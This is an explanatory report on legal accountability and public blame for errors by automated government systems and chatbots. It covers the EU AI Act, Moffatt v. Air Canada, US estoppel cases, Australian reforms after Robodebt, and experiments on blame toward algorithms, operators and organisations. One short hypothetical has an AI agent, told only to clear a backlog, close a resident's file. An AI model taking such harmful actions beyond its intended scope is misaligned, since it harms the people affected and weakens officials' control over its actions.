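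The Act also gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk system harms them. The public body must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The amended timetable in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* postpones the sections that define high-risk systems and set out their users' duties. The right to an explanation is in a different chapter, so it appears to have applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and because the rules defining them are not yet in force, it is doubtful whether anyone can use it before December 2027.

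The EU also weakened one duty that already applied. Organisations had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, and now they only have to take measures that support such understanding. But the amendments also allow more organisations to use sensitive data, under strict conditions, to look for bias. For example, a city may need data on applicants' ethnicity to check whether its permit-scoring tool disadvantages an ethnic minority.

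A system like Robodebt might fall outside the AI Act, because the Act's definition of AI is not meant to cover software that only carries out rules written by people. Article 22 of the GDPR has no such limit, and Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the amended Act leaves the GDPR in force. Unlike the AI Act, the GDPR also gives people a right to compensation for damage caused by a violation. Each EU country decides how far regulators can fine its public bodies under the AI Act.

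### When an official system gives wrong advice

An agency's chatbot can cause someone to lose money by giving wrong advice, even if it doesn't decide anything. The best-known ruling on such advice concerns an airline. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. According to the chatbot, customers who had already travelled could apply for the discount within 90 days of buying a ticket. Moffatt bought two tickets for C$1,630.36 and applied in time. Air Canada refused the discount because its policy did not allow applications after travel.

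In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was part of the airline's website. The chatbot's wrong answer had linked to a page with the correct policy, but Rivers saw no reason why customers should check one part of a website against another. He found Air Canada negligent and awarded C$650.88 in damages, the difference between what Moffatt had paid and the discounted price with taxes and fees.

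Air Canada had to pay for its chatbot's careless advice because it owed the customer a duty of care. Rivers did not find that the chatbot had made a contract on the airline's behalf. He based the duty on the commercial relationship between the airline and the customer, so his ruling does not establish that a government owes the same duty to everyone who uses its chatbot.

US law gives much less protection to people who rely on wrong advice from the federal government. In *Federal Crop Insurance Corporation v. Merrill* (1947), Idaho farmers had told a local committee acting for a federal insurer that they were reseeding most of their wheat. The committee assured them that the whole crop qualified for insurance. After a drought destroyed the crop, the insurer refused to pay for the reseeded wheat, which its regulations excluded. The Supreme Court ruled for the insurer by five votes to four.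 The majority held that the regulations bound the farmers, whether or not they had read them, because the government had published them in its official journal, the *Federal Register*. Moffatt, by contrast, did not have to check another page of the airline's website.

The farmers' argument was a form of estoppel, a legal rule that can stop someone from going back on a statement after another person has reasonably relied on it. The Supreme Court restricted it further in *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990). Charles Richmond, a retired navy welder, had asked navy staff how much he could earn without losing his disability pension. They gave him an outdated rule, so he earned too much and lost six months of benefits worth $3,993. The Court held that he could not recover the money, because under the Constitution only Congress can authorise payments from the Treasury. If wrong advice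 could create a right to payment, an official's mistake could override the law. The Court also feared that agencies would give less advice if such claims were allowed.

The Court did not rule out estoppel against the government entirely, but noted that it had reversed every lower-court finding of estoppel it had reviewed. Richmond could not easily have used Moffatt's argument either, because the federal law that lets people sue the government for negligence excludes claims for misrepresentation. People who face punishment have better protection. In *Raley v. Ohio* (1959), the Court overturned convictions of witnesses who had refused to answer questions after officials told them they had a right to refuse.

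Some state courts allow estoppel against cities when the injustice would be serious enough, but New York's courts rarely do. In *Parkview Associates v. City of New York* (1988), the state's highest court let the city revoke part of a building permit it had issued by mistake, and the developer eventually had to remove 12 floors from a Manhattan tower. Under such a strict rule, a resident who relies on a city chatbot's wrong answer is unlikely to win an estoppel claim.

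The constitutional argument in *Richmond* is a good reason for not letting a chatbot's answers override the law on benefits, but a weaker reason for leaving the whole loss with the person who asked. A legislature could keep eligibility rules intact and still fund compensation for wrong advice. Australia has a scheme that lets federal agencies compensate people for defective administration, including bad advice, but payment is discretionary. Pintarich might also have had a better chance with estoppel or contract than with the argument he used. The judges raised both at the appeal hearing but ruled that it was too late to add them, because the tax office might have brought different evidence at the trial if he had made those arguments there.

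### Australia's unfinished reform

After Robodebt, the Royal Commission recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automation in public services. It also wanted a public body with power "to monitor and audit automated decision-making processes" (quoted in iTnews, *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*). The government accepted all the recommendations at least in principle, but it promised only to consider action on these two (iTnews, *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*).

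The Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* summarises a public consultation, held from November 2024 to January 2025, on the framework the Royal Commission had recommended. In July 2026, three years after the Commission reported, the government put the Attorney-General in charge of developing the framework. Kate Chaney, an independent MP, introduced her own bill on 7 September. According to OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), it would require federal agencies to assess risks and explain automated decisions to the people affected, and would generally stop them from automating decisions that require discretion. In *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), Chaney pointed out that the recommended framework still didn't exist. Bills from individual MPs seldom become law without government support.

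Agencies have continued to automate in the meantime, often without telling the public. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* describes a review of the websites of 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions, only four of which disclosed that they did so. In November 2025 the government made a tool mandatory for classifying how much support older people could receive at home. Human assessors collect the information but can't override the result, and the tool placed some people whose health had worsened in a lower category. The department received 834 requests for internal review. The Senate has passed a bill to let assessors override the tool, but as of July the lower house had not.

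*'Flawed and dangerous' welfare compliance reboot* (Brookes, 2026) reported that some of Australia's most severe automated welfare penalties were due to resume in late October 2026. The government had begun suspending them more than two years earlier because of IT errors and failures to implement social security policy correctly. The department responsible promised IT changes and better training, but welfare advocates said it had not shown that it had fixed the unlawful decision-making.

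A government bill on disability support would go further by letting computers make "evaluative determinations". According to iTnews, the government says this includes exercising discretion and forming "a state of mind", which is close to what the majority found missing in *Pintarich*. The bill would so make it harder for an agency to deny that it had made a decision, but it would also let software make judgements that the law currently leaves to people. Ed Santow, a former human rights commissioner, warned that people would find it harder to get such decisions reviewed.

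## Do citizens blame government less when a machine made the error?

Courts usually hold a public body responsible for what its software does, but citizens may assign blame differently. To test whether people blame a government office less when software makes the error, researchers show them pairs of stories. In both stories, for example, a city housing office wrongly ends a tenant's rent subsidy, but a clerk makes the mistake in one and the office's software makes it in the other.

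One prediction is that citizens will blame government less for a machine's error. People tend to blame someone for harm that person caused, intended or could have prevented, and nobody at the housing office decided to end this tenant's subsidy. Software might then protect leaders from blame, as the involvement of experts did in the Chinese experiment on budget crises.

The rival prediction is that people blame whoever had the duty. The office must pay eligible tenants no matter which tools it uses, so it is functionally responsible in both versions and people should blame it equally. They might blame it more for the software's mistake if they think it should never have let software decide.

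### Less blame in China, no less responsibility in the Netherlands

Tao, Wan and Wen (2025), in *The effects of artificial intelligence and victims' deservingness information on citizens' blame*, gave 1,098 Chinese citizens stories about administrative errors. Respondents blamed government authorities less when AI had made the wrong decision, or an official had made it with AI's help, than when a human had made it alone. Both results support the first prediction.

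Respondents also blamed the authorities more when the story disclosed how deserving of help the victim was. For example, readers may care more about the lost subsidy if they know that the tenant is a widow who stopped work because of illness. In a real scandal, the two effects could work against each other. An early report of a "system error" affecting thousands of unnamed people might bring an agency little blame, but later interviews with victims might bring much more.

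The Dutch experiment favours the second prediction. Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision*, surveyed 2,483 people in the Netherlands about discrimination in public services by humans and by algorithms. They preregistered the study, recording their plans before collecting the data. Respondents held public organisations no less responsible for discrimination by an algorithm than for discrimination by a human, though it mattered whether the organisation had developed the algorithm itself.

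Finding no difference is weaker evidence than finding one, because an experiment can miss a small effect, but this experiment was large enough for its result to be informative. If 2,483 people are split evenly between two stories, an experiment has about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.11 standard deviations (a standard deviation is the usual measure of how widely answers vary). Comparisons between smaller groups could miss somewhat larger differences, but they would probably have detected a large reduction in blame.

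### Weaker outrage at algorithms, but not always at their owners

Psychologists had already found a reason to expect that people would blame government less for a machine's error. Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, ran eight studies of discrimination in hiring by private companies. In one, 770 Americans read that a company had hired almost no women as software engineers, although many had applied. Either a human resources specialist or a self-learning algorithm had screened the applications and systematically given women lower ratings. Participants then rated, from 0 to 100, how angry, outraged and disgusted they were at this. The average was 73.4 for the human and 61.1 for the algorithm, a difference of 0.42 standard deviations.

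The researchers had started with 240 participants, found no significant difference and then recruited more, which raises the risk of a chance finding. But five further experiments showed the same pattern. The difference ranged from 0.26 standard deviations among 1,503 people in the UK who read about discrimination against women to 0.80 among 122 people who read about racial discrimination. The UK figure is probably more reliable, since small samples often exaggerate effects.

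Participants were less outraged at the algorithm mainly because they thought it was less prejudiced. To test this explanation, Bigman and colleagues varied what participants knew about the programmers. On a seven-point scale, outrage averaged 5.85 when a human had discriminated and 5.52 when an algorithm had. If participants learned that the algorithm came from a company hostile to women, the average rose to 5.83, about the same as for the human. If it came from a company known for treating women well, the average fell to 4.96. Participants may simply have disliked the first company, which could have affected their answers. Even so, blaming an algorithm rather than a human did little to reduce outrage when participants knew that apparently sexist people had made it.

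All these figures measure outrage at the discrimination itself. The company's reputation is a closer comparison with an agency's, but the results for reputation are less consistent. In one study, 458 participants rated their outrage at AeonTech's hiring practices before and after learning about the discrimination.

| Screening by | Outrage before | Outrage after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human specialist | 11.4 | 60.2 | 48.7 |
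| Algorithm | 23.6 | 64.5 | 40.9 |

As Bigman and colleagues had predicted, the discrimination increased outrage less when an algorithm was responsible. But participants had disliked the use of an algorithm from the start, so they ended up at least as angry with the company that used one, though the final difference was not statistically significant. For a government, the final level of anger probably matters more than the increase, since voters are just as angry whether or not they disliked the software beforehand. Asking participants for their initial views may also have influenced their later answers by reminding them of their objections to the software.

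Another study did find slightly less blame when an algorithm was involved. Participants compared two companies that had discriminated, one using an algorithm and the other a human, and rated how far each deserved blame, punishment and anger. The company with the algorithm scored 54.4 and the one with the human 59.7, a difference of about 0.19 standard deviations. When the companies had instead hired unusually many women, the one with the algorithm received less praise, 41.9 against 50.8. An agency that automates to avoid blame might therefore also get less credit when things go well.

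Less outrage does not necessarily mean less demand for action. Bigman and colleagues asked 155 technology workers in Norway to imagine that their own company had discriminated against women in hiring. They were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated than when a human did. But there was no significant difference in how strongly they thought the company should apologise publicly, investigate and try to hire more women, though the sample was too small to rule out a modest one.

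The largest gap at company level concerned legal liability. When 225 men rated how liable AeonTech was for intentional discrimination, their ratings averaged 49.1 for the algorithm and 66.6 for the human. But the questions were about whether the company had acted with discriminatory intent, and people are usually less ready to attribute intentions to software than to a person. The tenant who lost her rent subsidy would not need to prove that anyone intended to discriminate against her. A study about an incorrect payment might find no such gap.

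Nearly all these participants were judging something that had happened to other people. In the British sample, men were clearly less outraged when an algorithm discriminated against women, while the reduction among women was smaller and fell just short of statistical significance. In *Like Human, Like Algorithm*, Sarial-Abi and Giannetti (2026) call the responses of people in legally protected groups a major unaddressed puzzle. Reduced blame from people who weren't harmed could still help a government at an election, since victims are usually a small minority, as in the Netherlands. It would help much less in dealing with the victims.

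### Judging the process more harshly

People may be less outraged by discrimination from an algorithm than from a person and still think the algorithm is a worse way to make decisions. In *Assessing and Suing an Algorithm*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Treyger, Taylor and colleagues (2023) ran a US survey experiment on decisions about employment and unemployment. Respondents judged algorithms more harshly than humans for otherwise identical decisions. They thought algorithms were more prone to error and less transparent, but did not consistently rate either as more biased.

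This result can be reconciled with the work on outrage. Treyger and colleagues asked whether a decision-making process was fair, and a process can seem unfair even when no one has bad motives. For example, the tenant might accept that the housing software has no ill will toward her and still object that it didn't take her letter into account or give a reason. Even Bigman and colleagues' participants, before they knew of any discrimination, thought it less acceptable for an algorithm to screen job applications than for a human to do so.

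White, non-Hispanic respondents penalised algorithms more heavily on fairness, accuracy and transparency than minority respondents did, so the criticism did not come mainly from the groups that algorithms have often harmed. The pattern was reversed on bias, but the difference was very small. Some minority respondents may have expected little better from human officials, though the study's main results don't show why the groups differed.

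Treyger and colleagues also asked whether people would take legal action over a bad decision. Respondents were no less willing to challenge an algorithm's decision than a human's, and if anything slightly more so. That counts against the fear that people will give up because there is no one to sue. But it is easier to say one would go to court than to do it. In Michigan, people appealed fewer than one in ten of the fraud findings in the state's final tally of reviewed and appealed cases, partly because many of them never saw the accusation. An algorithm can protect an agency from legal challenge by making its decisions hard to notice, even if people would be willing to sue.

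### Blame is not a fixed sum

People can blame the software more without blaming the government less, because there isn't a fixed amount of blame to divide between them. If a bus company knowingly sends out a drunk driver and he crashes, a passenger can completely blame both the driver, who shouldn't have driven, and the company, which should have stopped him.

Some surveys word the question so that blame has to add up to a fixed total. Suppose Maya and Omar each rate blame for the lost rent subsidy from 0 to 6.

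| | Software | Supplier | Housing office | Office's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | 0 | 3 | 5 | 5 ÷ 8 = 62.5% |
| Omar | 4 | 3 | 5 | 5 ÷ 12 = 41.7% |

Maya and Omar blame the office equally. But if a survey made them divide 100% of the blame among the three, and they kept the same proportions, Omar would appear to blame the office a third less than Maya, only because he is willing to blame software.

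In the first of three studies in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, Joo asked 180 people about incidents modelled on real ones, such as a photo service that labelled pictures of Black people as gorillas. Participants divided 100% of the responsibility among the AI, its programmer, the company and the government. For each extra point on a seven-point scale of how much of a mind they attributed to the AI, such as awareness or feelings, the AI's share rose by 3.8 percentage points and the company's fell by 3.0. The fixed total meant that a larger share for the AI had to reduce someone else's, but the programmer's and government's shares showed no significant decline. In the next study, Joo had participants rate each party separately, without a fixed total, to avoid bias from the forced choice.

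*Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) provides the best evidence from separate ratings of each party's blame. Across three studies, 1,153 people in the United States read about an AI system that rejected a job applicant or gave a hospital patient low priority. They rated how much blame the AI, its developer and the organisation using it each deserved, on a scale from 0 to 6. The organisation using the AI corresponds to a public agency that buys or builds a system.

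In some versions, the system gave the person's sex or race as the reason for its decision. This increased blame for the developer and, to a lesser extent, for the organisation, but had little or no effect on blame for the AI. A harmless explanation, such as the applicant's lack of experience, did not significantly change blame for any of the three. An agency probably can't expect less blame just because its software gives reasons. In the hospital stories, participants who read that the patient died blamed all three more than those who read that she saw a doctor and received medication, and the increase was largest for the hospital.

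Lima and colleagues then examined the reasons participants gave for their ratings of the AI. The table gives the difference in blame, in points on the 0-to-6 scale, between people who gave each kind of reason and people who did not, after adjusting for which version of the story they read. Some people gave more than one reason.

| Reason given | Blame for the AI | Blame for the developer | Blame for the organisation using it |
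|---|---|---|---|
| The AI made the decision or is at fault | +1.77 | +0.33 | −0.04 |
| A machine cannot be to blame | −1.36 | −0.29 | +0.02 |
| Humans programmed the AI | −1.02 | +0.51 | +0.13 |
| Humans should supervise the AI | +0.10 | −0.36 | +0.45 |

People who held the machine at fault blamed it much more than others did, but they blamed the organisation using it almost exactly as much as others did. Given the number of participants, any reduction in blame for the organisation is probably no more than about a third of a point. They also blamed the developer slightly more, perhaps because some saw the AI and its maker as almost the same thing.

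Grouping the same answers differently gives some support to the idea that a machine shields its owner from blame. In both hospital studies, people who mentioned the developer or the hospital when explaining their rating of the AI blamed the hospital slightly more than people who did not. Focusing on the AI may therefore slightly reduce blame for the hospital, though this accounted for only about 1% to 2% of the variation in answers. Neither comparison can establish cause and effect, because participants chose their own explanations. An AI made the decision in every version, so the studies did not test whether people would have blamed the hospital more for a nurse's mistake.

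Participants also rated how responsible each party had been for making sure the decision was correct. In the last study, the average rating was 3.27 for the AI, 4.33 for the developer and 4.93 for the hospital. This fits the prediction that people assign blame according to each party's duty. Many people would blame a machine for a bad decision, but they expect the organisation that uses it to prevent such decisions.

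People can also blame a machine's owner more when they blame the machine less. *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence*, a review of research on trust, describes work on service mistakes that cost customers money. Participants held a robot less responsible than a human worker for the same mistake and thought the company should bear more responsibility, probably because they believed the robot had less control over the task. In the housing case, the office would have a partial excuse if a clerk had ignored his training, but not if software had followed its settings.

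### Human-like machines and chatbots

Most of these experiments concern systems that score, rank or reject people. A public agency's chatbot talks with residents, often under its own name, so people might treat it more like an employee. In one of Joo's experiments, some participants read about an AI called Tay, "a tall 30-year-old male" who liked coffee and hiking and had a dog, while others read about an AI with no such description. Participants attributed somewhat more of a mind to Tay, and across Joo's three studies, people blamed an AI more when they saw it as having a mind.

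Describing an algorithm as human-like did not increase outrage in Bigman and colleagues' work. They told some of their 737 participants that AeonTech's algorithm was a mathematical tool, and others that it developed its own tastes and preferences, like a person on a hiring committee. The second group rated the algorithm as more prejudiced (59.8 versus 46.4 on the 100-point scale), but the two groups were almost equally outraged (51.8 versus 52.1). The researchers suggest that seeing the algorithm as human-like also made people more forgiving, which cancelled out the effect of its apparent prejudice.

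Giving a city's chatbot a name and a friendly manner might lead residents to blame it more for a wrong answer, but not necessarily to blame the city less. They would probably still want a person to answer for the mistake. A chatbot can apologize, but it cannot lose a job over the error. *When artificial intelligence meets accountability* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested nine combinations of who accounts for public decisions made with AI and who holds them to account. Citizens saw humans as more legitimate in this relationship than AI systems.

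Unlike scoring models and chatbots, AI agents can take several actions before anyone notices a mistake. Suppose an official tells an agent only to clear a backlog, and it closes a resident's file. People might assign less blame because the official had less control than if he had approved a single score, but they might also assign more because they think it reckless to give software so much freedom. Results about scoring models don't show which effect would be stronger.

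### Why the Chinese and Dutch results differ

The two experiments on government differ in what they measured, what went wrong, where they took place and what respondents had experienced. Any of these differences could explain why respondents blamed Chinese authorities less for a machine's error than for a person's, but held Dutch public bodies equally responsible for both.

The difference between outrage and blame explains part of the wider disagreement. Bigman and colleagues consistently found that people were less outraged at the discriminatory act when an algorithm was responsible. Their outrage at the company and their blame of it were only slightly lower or no lower, and the large gap in legal liability came from questions about intent. Dutch citizens might feel less angry about an algorithm's discrimination and still hold the public body fully responsible. But this difference cannot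 explain the Chinese result, because Tao and colleagues also asked about the authorities.

The Chinese and Dutch results may differ because the Chinese experiment measured blame and the Dutch one measured responsibility, which people can judge separately. Chinese respondents might have thought that an authority was responsible for its AI's error but less at fault for it. If so, the two results would be compatible. Researchers could test this fairly cheaply by asking the same people about both blame and responsibility.

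Another difference is that the Chinese stories concerned administrative errors, while the Dutch ones concerned discrimination. According to Bigman and colleagues, people are less outraged by an algorithm because they think it is less prejudiced. Prejudice matters for discrimination but hardly at all for an ordinary mistake, such as a clerk adding up a tenant's income incorrectly. At first sight, then, using an algorithm should have reduced blame more in the Dutch experiment, but the reduction appeared in the Chinese one.

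Lima and colleagues' work suggests how discrimination might have the opposite effect. An openly discriminatory explanation increased blame for the humans and organisations behind an AI much more than for the AI itself. People may see a wrong sum as an ordinary computer error but think a public body has a special duty to ensure its software does not discriminate. This account would fit both the Chinese and the Dutch experiments. It is plausible but untested, because Lima and colleagues had no human decision-maker for comparison, and neither experiment randomly varied whether people read about an ordinary error or discrimination.

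National differences are harder to assess because China and the Netherlands have each produced only one experiment on government errors, so nobody can separate the effect of nationality from everything else that differed. Citizens in the two countries may have different expectations of officials, different experience with government technology and different degrees of freedom to criticise the authorities in a survey. The evidence does not fit a simple contrast between China and the West, because Western results also conflict. Bigman and colleagues found weaker outrage at algorithms in the United States, Britain and Norway, while Treyger and colleagues found harsher judgements of algorithms in the United States. Differences between the questions asked can evidently matter as much as differences between countries.

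The childcare-benefits scandal is the most obvious possible explanation for the Dutch result. By the time of the experiment, Dutch people had heard about it for years, and many had probably learned to consider the role of the officials who chose an algorithm. The government's admission of institutional racism could have had a similar effect to the information about sexist programmers in Bigman and colleagues' experiment. People also tend to generalise from one failed algorithm to others, which is called algorithmic transference, so they might have extended their distrust to an invented system.

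Some indirect evidence supports this. Treyger and colleagues found that people with more exposure to algorithmic decisions, especially ones that seemed unfair, tended to be more sceptical of such decisions in general. But being sceptical of algorithms is different from blaming the government that uses them. No one ran the Dutch experiment before the scandal, so Dutch citizens may already have thought this way before it. A comparison with Belgium or Germany would help, though those countries differ from the Netherlands in other ways too. Researchers could also remind a random half of Dutch respondents about the scandal before they read the story. This would show whether the reminder changes their responses, but not how living with the scandal for years has affected them.

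We can therefore tell from the existing data that outrage and blame of the organisation do not always change together, but not which of the other explanations is correct. A better test would use the same stories and questions in each country, and randomly vary both who made the decision and whether it was an ordinary error or discrimination. It would need about 800 people to detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between responses to a human and to an algorithm, and about 3,200 in each country to detect whether that difference is 0.2 standard deviations larger for ordinary errors than for discrimination.

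Studies with realistic consequences would also help. *Algorithmic Inequality, Contestability, and Policy Support*, a study plan from the University of Bologna, describes a two-wave survey experiment with about 12,000 people in Italy, scheduled to begin in February 2026. Participants would face an algorithm that allocates vouchers, with randomly assigned outcomes and choices that carry real incentives. They would be reacting to something that had happened to them, which would put them much closer to the position of a tenant who has lost her subsidy.

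## Who gets the blame when an official approved the output or a supplier built the system?

Most of the experiments so far compared a machine's decision with a person's, but public agencies usually combine the two. When the city in the earlier example stopped Anna's disability benefit, a supplier had written the software, a caseworker had approved its output, and a director and a councillor were in charge of both. People could blame any of them for her loss, but the caseworker is the easiest to find.

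### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes cases in which the nearest human operator takes the blame for an automated system's failure, despite having had little control over the system. The name comes from the part of a car that collapses in a crash and absorbs the force to protect the people inside. Blaming the operator protects the technology's reputation, and with it the people who designed and managed the system.

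One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level, so the operators relied on a misleading reading, concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the core melted. News reports mainly blamed human error, meaning the operators' errors. They paid less attention to the control room's designers, or to the managers who had ignored recurring clogs and told workers to cut corners when testing valves.

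Elish found a similar pattern after a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Within days, the local police chief said the company was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Federal investigators later reported that the software failed to recognise the pedestrian, and that the car's factory-fitted emergency braking was disabled while Uber's software was driving. The safety driver, who had been looking down, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and Uber faced no criminal charges.

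Elish accepts that the operators in these cases made mistakes, but argues that their share of the blame was out of proportion to their control. She chose a handful of famous accidents and studied the press coverage, which can show that moral crumple zones exist but not how common they are. She also gives a counterexample from the 1980s, when a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses and the press blamed the computer instead of the technicians. The technicians had no way of knowing that the machine had malfunctioned, and by the time the public heard about the accidents, months of investigation had already traced the fault to the manufacturer.

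Large benefit scandals resemble the Therac-25 in that respect. The errors emerge over years, from thousands of cases, and investigators have time to find out who designed the rules. The Australian and Dutch inquiries focused on ministers, senior officials and institutions. In Michigan, a judge dismissed the claims against three officials who had not designed or approved the procedures. A caseworker probably faces a greater risk of blame when the news reports a single dramatic error and names the caseworker.

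### Why officials approve wrong outputs

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when there is reason to doubt it. Suppose Anna's caseworker has approved 400 outputs this month and found no errors. By the 401st, she may be checking only that the form is complete. Elish describes research finding that pilots become less attentive as automation increases and lose skills they no longer practise. Two of the three pilots on Air France Flight 447 had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated aircraft. In 2009, ice blocked the plane's speed sensors and the autopilot abruptly disengaged, leaving the crew to fly manually. They stalled the plane, and all 228 people on board died.

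Officials may also approve an output they doubt because they expect less blame for approving it than for overruling it. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy, in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* (2024), describe research by Albright on bail decisions in Kentucky. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation from an algorithm made a lenient decision about 50% more likely. Albright thinks judges expected part of the blame to fall on the recommendation if the decision turned out badly. From outside, this looks the same as automation bias, but the remedies differ. Training in the software's weaknesses might help an official who trusts it too much, but it would do little for one who already distrusts it and is afraid to overrule it.

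Some officials have no real choice. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) studied how a lack of choice affects people's sense of responsibility. They had 274 people watch videos from a delivery drone and choose how to respond to ten emergencies. Software blocked actions it classified as unsafe, leaving each person with six, four, two or one. The last flight crashed whatever they did.

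People who had only one action to choose from felt less responsible for a drone crash than everyone else. Those with two felt about as responsible as those with six. Everyone could also reject all the actions on offer, but people almost never did, probably because doing nothing could not save the drone. An official who can only approve an output or leave a case unresolved is in a similar position. Adding a "reject" button would not necessarily make that official feel responsible for the result.

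These participants were judging themselves, whereas Anna would see a letter with the caseworker's name on it and know nothing about the buttons on the screen. If she blames the caseworker as much as she would blame someone with a free choice, the caseworker is in a moral crumple zone. To test this directly, researchers would have to vary how much control an official had and ask outsiders to assign blame.

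### Does working with a machine increase a person's share?

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) came fairly close to such a test. In four experiments, about 1,800 people in the United States read about a pair that processed bank loans and made an error, such as discriminating against applicants or lending more than customers could repay. The pair was either two employees or an employee and an AI system. Participants were not told which of the two had caused the error.

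In four experiments, participants gave an employee more of the responsibility when the employee's partner was an AI than when it was a human. The difference ranged from 7 to 14 points on a scale from 0 to 100. In one experiment, participants who read that the pair had falsified customers' financial information gave the employee 65.6 points with an AI partner and 51.4 with a human one. The difference appeared even when participants imagined themselves as the employee, although people usually prefer to blame someone else.

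Nyilasy and colleagues think people see an AI as less autonomous than a human, and so assume the human was the one exercising judgement. In the experiment that tested this, perceived autonomy accounted for somewhat less than half of the effect. This explanation helps reconcile their results with the drone study. An employee paired with an AI seems free to overrule it, whereas the drone overseers with one option knew they had no alternative.

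The scale in these experiments had the employee at one end and the partner at the other, so any responsibility participants did not give to the AI went to the human. As with Maya and Omar's ratings of the lost rent subsidy, the employee might have received the same blame in both stories if participants had rated each party separately.

*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) placed a stricter version of the same constraint on American mock jurors. The researchers asked 199 people to divide the fault for harms involving generative AI, such as a faked kidnapping and a loss of data, among the victim, the person using the AI, the company that deployed it, and the AI itself. About 36% of participants gave the AI some of the fault. They then learned that an AI is not a legal person and cannot be at fault in law, and divided the fault again.

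In 27% to 73% of the cases where participants had blamed the AI, depending on how the researchers measured the shift, some of that blame moved to the user or the victim rather than the company. That range is too wide to establish how common the problem is, but the finding suggests a risk for public services. If people first blame the software and then hear that software can't be at fault, some may decide that the caseworker should have checked, or that Anna should have explained the deposit in her account.

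### A judge, an algorithm and a fatal crash

Ozer and colleagues tested whether an official can reduce blame by following an algorithm. In their story, a judge gives probation instead of jail to a man convicted of repeated drunk driving. The man later drives drunk again and kills a pedestrian.

One group of respondents read that the judge had decided alone. Others read that the judge had received advice from an algorithm, an experienced probation officer, or both. The judge either followed advice to release the man or overruled advice to jail him. Respondents rated how much they blamed the judge on a scale from 1 to 10. Like many legal scholars and ethicists, the researchers had predicted that following the algorithm would reduce blame and overruling it would increase blame.

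In two combined representative US samples of 923 and 1,842 people, respondents blamed a judge who followed the algorithm roughly 0.8 points more on a ten-point scale than a judge who decided alone. They blamed a judge who overruled it roughly 0.5 points more. The difference between following and overruling was not statistically significant, nor did blame differ significantly by whether the advice came from the algorithm or a probation officer. Respondents also blamed the algorithm when it had recommended release, but they did not blame the judge any less for that. None of this affected how likely they were to vote for the judge.

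A second study, with 1,423 people, compared only the judge who decided alone, the one who followed the algorithm and the one who overruled it. Blame again seemed slightly higher with the algorithm, but the average differences were no longer statistically significant, so the increase in the first study may have been partly due to chance. The results are much stronger evidence against the original prediction than for an increase in blame, because following the algorithm did not protect the judge in any of the three samples.

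The second study also examined why. Respondents who had read about a judge following the algorithm were more likely to say that the judge should have relied more on personal judgement, and people who held this view blamed the judge more. One respondent said of judges that "they hold the office". On this view, the public gives a judge the job of judging, and a judge who adopts someone else's answer has not done it. A judge who overrules the algorithm has clearly used personal judgement and so avoids this complaint, but can still be criticised for judging badly.

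Ozer and colleagues estimated that this sense of abdication accounted for about 66% of the effect of following the algorithm. That estimate deserves little weight because the overall effect in the same sample was too small to distinguish from zero. Respondents also gave their views on the judge's role after learning about the death, so some may have blamed the judge first and then looked for something the judge should have done differently. Abdication is a plausible explanation, but a stronger test would randomly vary whether the judge studied the file before agreeing with the algorithm.

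The averages also hid a disagreement among respondents. When the judge overruled the algorithm, people with the greatest trust in experts blamed the judge about 33% more than those with the least trust. Ignoring expert advice looks reckless to someone who trusts experts, but a sceptic may see it as good sense. Most respondents did not trust experts enough to blame the judge more for overruling the algorithm, which helps explain why doing so added so little blame on average.

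This weakens the case for officials following software just to be safe, since the public apparently won't blame them less for it. But officials may worry more about a supervisor, an auditor or a lawyer, who can point to the ignored warning in the file, and the experiment included none of them. A judge also has high status and obvious authority to disagree, so the results may not apply to a caseworker with four minutes for each file and a screen that gives no reasons.

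### Can people escape punishment by delegating to a machine?

In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022) reached a more worrying conclusion from a laboratory experiment with real money. They recruited 149 people at a German university. Each participant solved ten visual puzzles, then chose whether to use their own answers to determine a stranger's bonus or to delegate the task. Some could delegate to another participant, and others to an algorithm programmed to make mistakes as often as the participants did. If a randomly chosen answer was wrong, the stranger got no bonus.

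The stranger could then raise or cut the decision-maker's pay by up to 40 units, worth €4. Strangers set these amounts in advance for every possible choice and outcome. On average, they raised pay even after failures, so "punishment" here usually meant a smaller reward.

| Outcome for the stranger | Whose work counted | Average reward when delegation was to a person | Average reward when delegation was to a machine |
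|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus | Decision-maker's own | 20.28 | 23.78 |
| Bonus | Delegate's | 20.94 | 27.00 |
| No bonus | Decision-maker's own | 7.29 | 8.53 |
| No bonus | Delegate's | 8.26 | 12.96 |

After a failure, people who had delegated to the machine received 4.43 units more than people who had relied on their own work, a statistically significant difference worth about 44 cents. People who had delegated to another person received 0.97 units more, which was not significant. Feier and colleagues concluded that decision-makers can avoid punishment more easily by delegating to machines than by delegating to people.

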